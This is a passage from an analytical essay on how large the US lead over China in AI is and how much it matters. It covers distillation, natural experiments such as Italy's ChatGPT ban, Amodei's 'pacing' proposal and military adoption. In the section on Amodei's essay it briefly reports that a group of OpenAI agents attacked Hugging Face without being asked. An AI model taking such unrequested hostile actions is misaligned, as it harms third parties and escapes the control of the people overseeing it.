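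Italy's ban on ChatGPT, from 31 March to 28 April 2023, is a cleaner experiment because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries kept access. Studies of Italian programmers on GitHub nevertheless disagree about its effect:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that they published fewer software releases on the first two business days, then quickly recovered.
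- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT.
- *Beyond Code* (2025) compared matched groups of programmers and found a 6.4% fall in productivity during the ban, with no significant difference once it ended.

The results depend on which programmers and which kind of output the researchers chose. Estimates of the ban's effect had opposite signs even though it had a clear start and affected many thousands of users, so comparing a handful of AI developers won't produce a firm answer. The ban also affected people who were using a model, and a rival training on the model's outputs might react quite differently.

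The American order of June 2026 was even less useful as an experiment because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), which left no unaffected users for comparison. An order that applied only to certain countries, and that the company could enforce, would be much more informative.

### Skills that public models reveal

Distillation can pass on only what a teacher's answers contain. If distillation drives the catch-up, followers should gain faster on skills that public American models display than on skills those models refuse to show, such as high-risk work in hacking and biology.

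Kimi K3 partly fits this pattern, since it was much further behind in hacking than in the overall rankings. But that may also be because long practical tests tend to show a larger gap than short public ones, whatever the subject, or because Moonshot put less effort into hacking.

K3 did much better at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. scaling01 places it at the frontier alongside Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of this skill. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to work on kernels, so this could reflect independent progress. But American models also write kernels for the public, and a follower could have learned from that code.

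A more convincing test would track followers' skills in both hacking and mathematics over time. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter filter on hacking requests, its outputs became less useful for training other models in hacking but probably remained about as useful for mathematics. If followers had been training on those outputs, their later models should have gained less in hacking than in mathematics.

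The method behind the ECI could help measure this, because it would show whether a follower kept scoring lower than predicted on hidden skills. Ho and colleagues found that the method's predictions explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Predictions for new tests of hacking or biology would be less reliable, because those tests usually have far fewer scores.

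Controlled experiments would give the clearest answer on distillation. A developer could train two copies of the same model, add a rival's outputs to the training data of only one, and compare the two on both the skills that the rival reveals and those it doesn't. The main weakness is that few developers would pay to train two frontier models for this, and results from small models might not hold for large ones.

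### Few models and badly timed policies

Even a good design needs enough models. Suppose the measured lag at each major Chinese release varies randomly by about 1.5 months around its average, and a restriction adds two months. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about nine major releases before the restriction and nine after. At six releases a year, that would take three years, during which nothing else important could happen.

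The rental rule, better defences against distillation and new models from both countries could all change the lag in 2027, and a single series of monthly figures can't separate their effects.

Governments also respond to the gap itself, so a small gap can lead to strict controls. If the US tightens controls whenever China comes close, strict controls and a small gap will appear together even if the controls work. Ineffective controls can also appear to work. Suppose the lag naturally varies between four and seven months and the US adds a rule each time it reaches four. The lag will then grow after every new rule, even if the rules have no effect.

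Policies adopted for unrelated reasons are therefore the most useful to researchers. The June order came after a jailbreak report, and the 2006 review dropped products for reasons largely unrelated to how innovative their Chinese buyers were. A future chip rule would be easier to study if the government, for purely administrative reasons, applied it to some regions or chip types a few months before others.

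### The data that would help most

Dates would help more than anything else developers could easily provide. In the worked example, unknown release delays account for three months of the final range's width, and test error accounts for 2.8 months. If the leader revealed that its delay had risen from 1.5 months to three, the estimate of true convergence would become 0.5 months, with a range of −0.9 to 1.9 months.

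That range still includes zero, so better tests are also needed to show that the follower really gained. If testers could cut the error in each lag from a month to about nine days, the range would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.9 months and no longer include zero.

An outside evaluator could give every leading developer's best internal model the same private test each quarter and publish only the gap between countries. This would directly measure how far one country's internal models lag another's and show whether a narrower public gap came from withheld models. However, Chinese developers are unlikely to hand unreleased models to an American agency, and American developers are unlikely to hand theirs to a Chinese one. A sealed test that each country's own institute ran under agreed rules might be more acceptable, though each side would have to trust the other to include its best model.

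A less ambitious version needs no access to the models. Developers could tell a trusted third party when they finish training a model and when staff start using it, and let it publish the dates a year later. By then the dates would reveal little of commercial value, but researchers could use them to correct estimates of the past lag.

Compute records come next, because they would make growth accounting possible for both countries. Even a rough figure for each American company's models would help. The problem is larger for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its public data cover only 10% to 20% of the country's AI computing performance, and suggests that export controls may have given owners more reason to keep their machines secret. Export controls, the policy researchers most want to evaluate, may therefore be making their own effects harder to measure.

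## How much does a lead of a few months matter to policy?

A few months' lead matters most in hacking and AI research, where a better model is useful almost at once. It matters less where the outcome depends on how quickly companies or armed forces adopt the technology. The lead also affects how much the United States can slow AI development for safety without falling behind China, a question that divided American companies and the White House in the autumn of 2026.

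### What each cause would mean for policy

In July, Kimi K3 seemed to be 1.2 months behind the US on the Artificial Analysis index, but it was probably at least 4.7 months behind if Mythos Preview is counted. An official who trusted the first figure might conclude that a two-month safety review would erase the US lead. By the second figure, the US would still be more than two months ahead after the review.

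If the gap appears to be narrowing because strong models are being withheld, the real lead is larger than it looks and there is less need for emergency measures. If followers are catching up through their own research, the lead is small, and restricting their access to American models would do little to slow them. If they depend on distilling American models, the lead is also small, but better defences against distillation could lengthen it.

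ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, without the benefits of following. It calls these benefits "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Drafting includes distillation, buying older training data at a discount, hearing which methods work and stealing secrets. The estimate relies on the Institute for Progress's 13-month figure for the compute gap. If that gap is instead 8.5 months, as faster growth in effective compute implies, drafting would save China only about two months.

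### Amodei's case for a longer lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. His proposal, "pacing", would let training continue while giving companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to check their work.

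In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow more. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and supports keeping the export controls.

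Suppose the US is six months ahead, both countries are improving by 15 ECI points a year, and the US then halves its pace. If China doesn't slow down, it catches up after a year. If China's pace falls by a quarter because there is less to copy, it catches up after two years. Amodei's limit is therefore strictest if followers progress independently, and looser if they rely on the leader.

In May, Anthropic gave another reason for wanting a long lead. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but competition between American companies creates much of the same pressure, which a longer lead over China wouldn't remove.

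President Trump opposes slowing AI down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the US is ahead and must stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins".

### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted tighter controls on China so that the US could feel comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer. Qian concludes from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which means slowing down will never become acceptable.

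Qian thinks the fear is greater than the measurements justify because people also consider other supposed Chinese advantages. One is talent, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the US but is short of advanced chips to use it on.

Amodei's writing suggests a rough number. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If all of that time had to come from the US lead, the US would need to be 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic said in May that the US and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of that size. This connection doesn't appear in either text, and the US could manage with a smaller lead if China also slowed down. Still, a stated target of this kind would answer Qian's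 objection better than "as large as possible" does.

Some writers think the US lead is already large enough to allow a slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi estimates a longer lead than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. One reason it gives is that each step up in ability takes many times more compute, so giving up some compute slows progress relatively little. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, halving the compute for a training run sets a developer back by only about two months.

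In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, so counting months is the wrong way to measure the lead. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. By those figures, the American developer could match its counterpart's research budget with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety work or customers.

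If more compute makes American research so much faster, China's lag should have been growing. It has been roughly flat on the ECI since early 2025, which gives some reason for doubt. Drafting could explain the flat lag, in which case followers would also benefit from any future burst of American research. Parrack accepts that a lead is illusory if a rival can steal a model's weights overnight, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

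### Does holding a model back use up the lead?

The effect of a delay depends on what the developer delays. Withholding a finished model loses the developer sales, but ChinaTalk expects it to preserve the real gap with China, and possibly widen it, because Chinese developers have less to learn from.

Delaying training shortens the lead unless rivals slow down too. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of such a lead. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm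 the delay.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This should slow progress less than an equally long delay in training, because researchers can keep working with the older models.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei doesn't specify in the quotation whose models the lead was over. His claim seems to contradict ChinaTalk's, but both could be true if he meant OpenAI's and Google's models. Those companies can keep advancing without Claude's outputs, while some Chinese developers seem to benefit from them.

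Withholding models will do less to preserve a lead if developers find other ways to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers now succeed in recovering hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But customers who use a model for coding can usually still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that.

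### What is a month worth when progress speeds up?

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A six-month lead therefore used to equal about 4 points and now equals about 7.5. If the frontier rose by 30 points a year, the same lead would equal 15. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, a model with a 7.5-point lead can complete tasks almost three times as long as its follower can, and one with a 15-point lead can complete tasks eight times as long.

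A pace of 30 points is conceivable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, so the ECI frontier may not speed up as much.

But the lead may not stay at six months if progress speeds up. The table starts with a six-month lead at 15 points a year and shows the position one year after the leader doubles its pace.

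| What the follower does | Score gap after a year | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| Doubles its pace six months later | 15 points | 6 months |
| Stays at 15 points a year | 22.5 points | 9 months |

We would expect the first row if the faster progress came from methods that spread immediately. The second fits a speed-up that begins when a developer's own models become good enough to help with research, because the follower's models would reach that level six months later. The third might happen if the follower had too few chips to use its models for research. A fall in the lag from six months to three could therefore mean only that both sides had sped up, with the score gap unchanged.

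Faster progress also makes delays matter more. A six-week delay equals about 1.7 ECI points when progress is 15 points a year and 3.5 points when it is 30. Drafting a law or repairing a hospital's software may take as long as before, so a six-month lead gives no more time for that work, but the models arriving at the end of it will be more dangerous.

### Can armed forces use a few months' lead?

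The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that a lead of three to six months is practically meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that people trust in operations. That requires clean data, secure places to run the model and clear rules on who may use it.

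Slow adoption alone doesn't cancel a lead, however. If American developers are six months ahead and both countries' forces take three years to adopt a new capability, American forces will still have it six months earlier. China would catch up only if its forces adopted the capability six months faster than American forces did. The Cipher Brief suggests that China can move faster because its government can direct technology companies, but it doesn't measure how long either side takes.

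Anthropic believes that a government could deploy some new capabilities, such as finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones, in "weeks, not years". This is most plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment. Using Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in April than in the whole of 2025. A few months' lead was useful there because it let defenders repair flaws before an attacker had an equally good model. Drone swarms are harder to deploy quickly because an enemy can cut their connection to a data centre, and a frontier model is too large to run on board.

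The two sides may therefore be right about different uses. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must cover, for how long, and how a slightly better model results in military domination.

### Is wide adoption worth more than a better model?

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the US as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that cheap, "good enough" models will matter more once they are running throughout its economy and in its machines. JPMorganChase thinks the US is still ahead overall, but that China is gaining in areas where its progress will be hardest to reverse. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but concedes that faster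 adoption could outweigh a deficit in capability.

How much a lead of a few months matters probably depends on the task. A factory that uses AI to schedule deliveries may gain little from a model six months newer. An attacker looking for a flaw that nobody else has found, or a developer using AI to design its next model, has much more reason to want the best model.

Adoption also depends on chips. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many copies. That weakens the Chinese bet wherever the amount of AI work matters. This advantage matters less for uses that need little computing, or if American companies are slow to find work for all those copies.

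### How China has responded

China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Both responses attack the motive for pacing and don't discuss the size of the lead. The accusation is easy to make because Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the US keeps restricting China's access to chips.

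Some Chinese specialists have been more open about the gap. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one cybersecurity analyst compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent had brought out a machine gun. Anthropic chose that quotation for a paper arguing for tighter controls, but it is consistent with Tang Jie's warning in January that the gap might be widening.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the US and China could hold useful talks on AI because the US was ahead, The Cipher Brief reports. The two countries agreed then to work on a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups, and in September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The US managed this with a lead of months, so it didn't need the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. But the lead did not persuade China to slow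 down. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.
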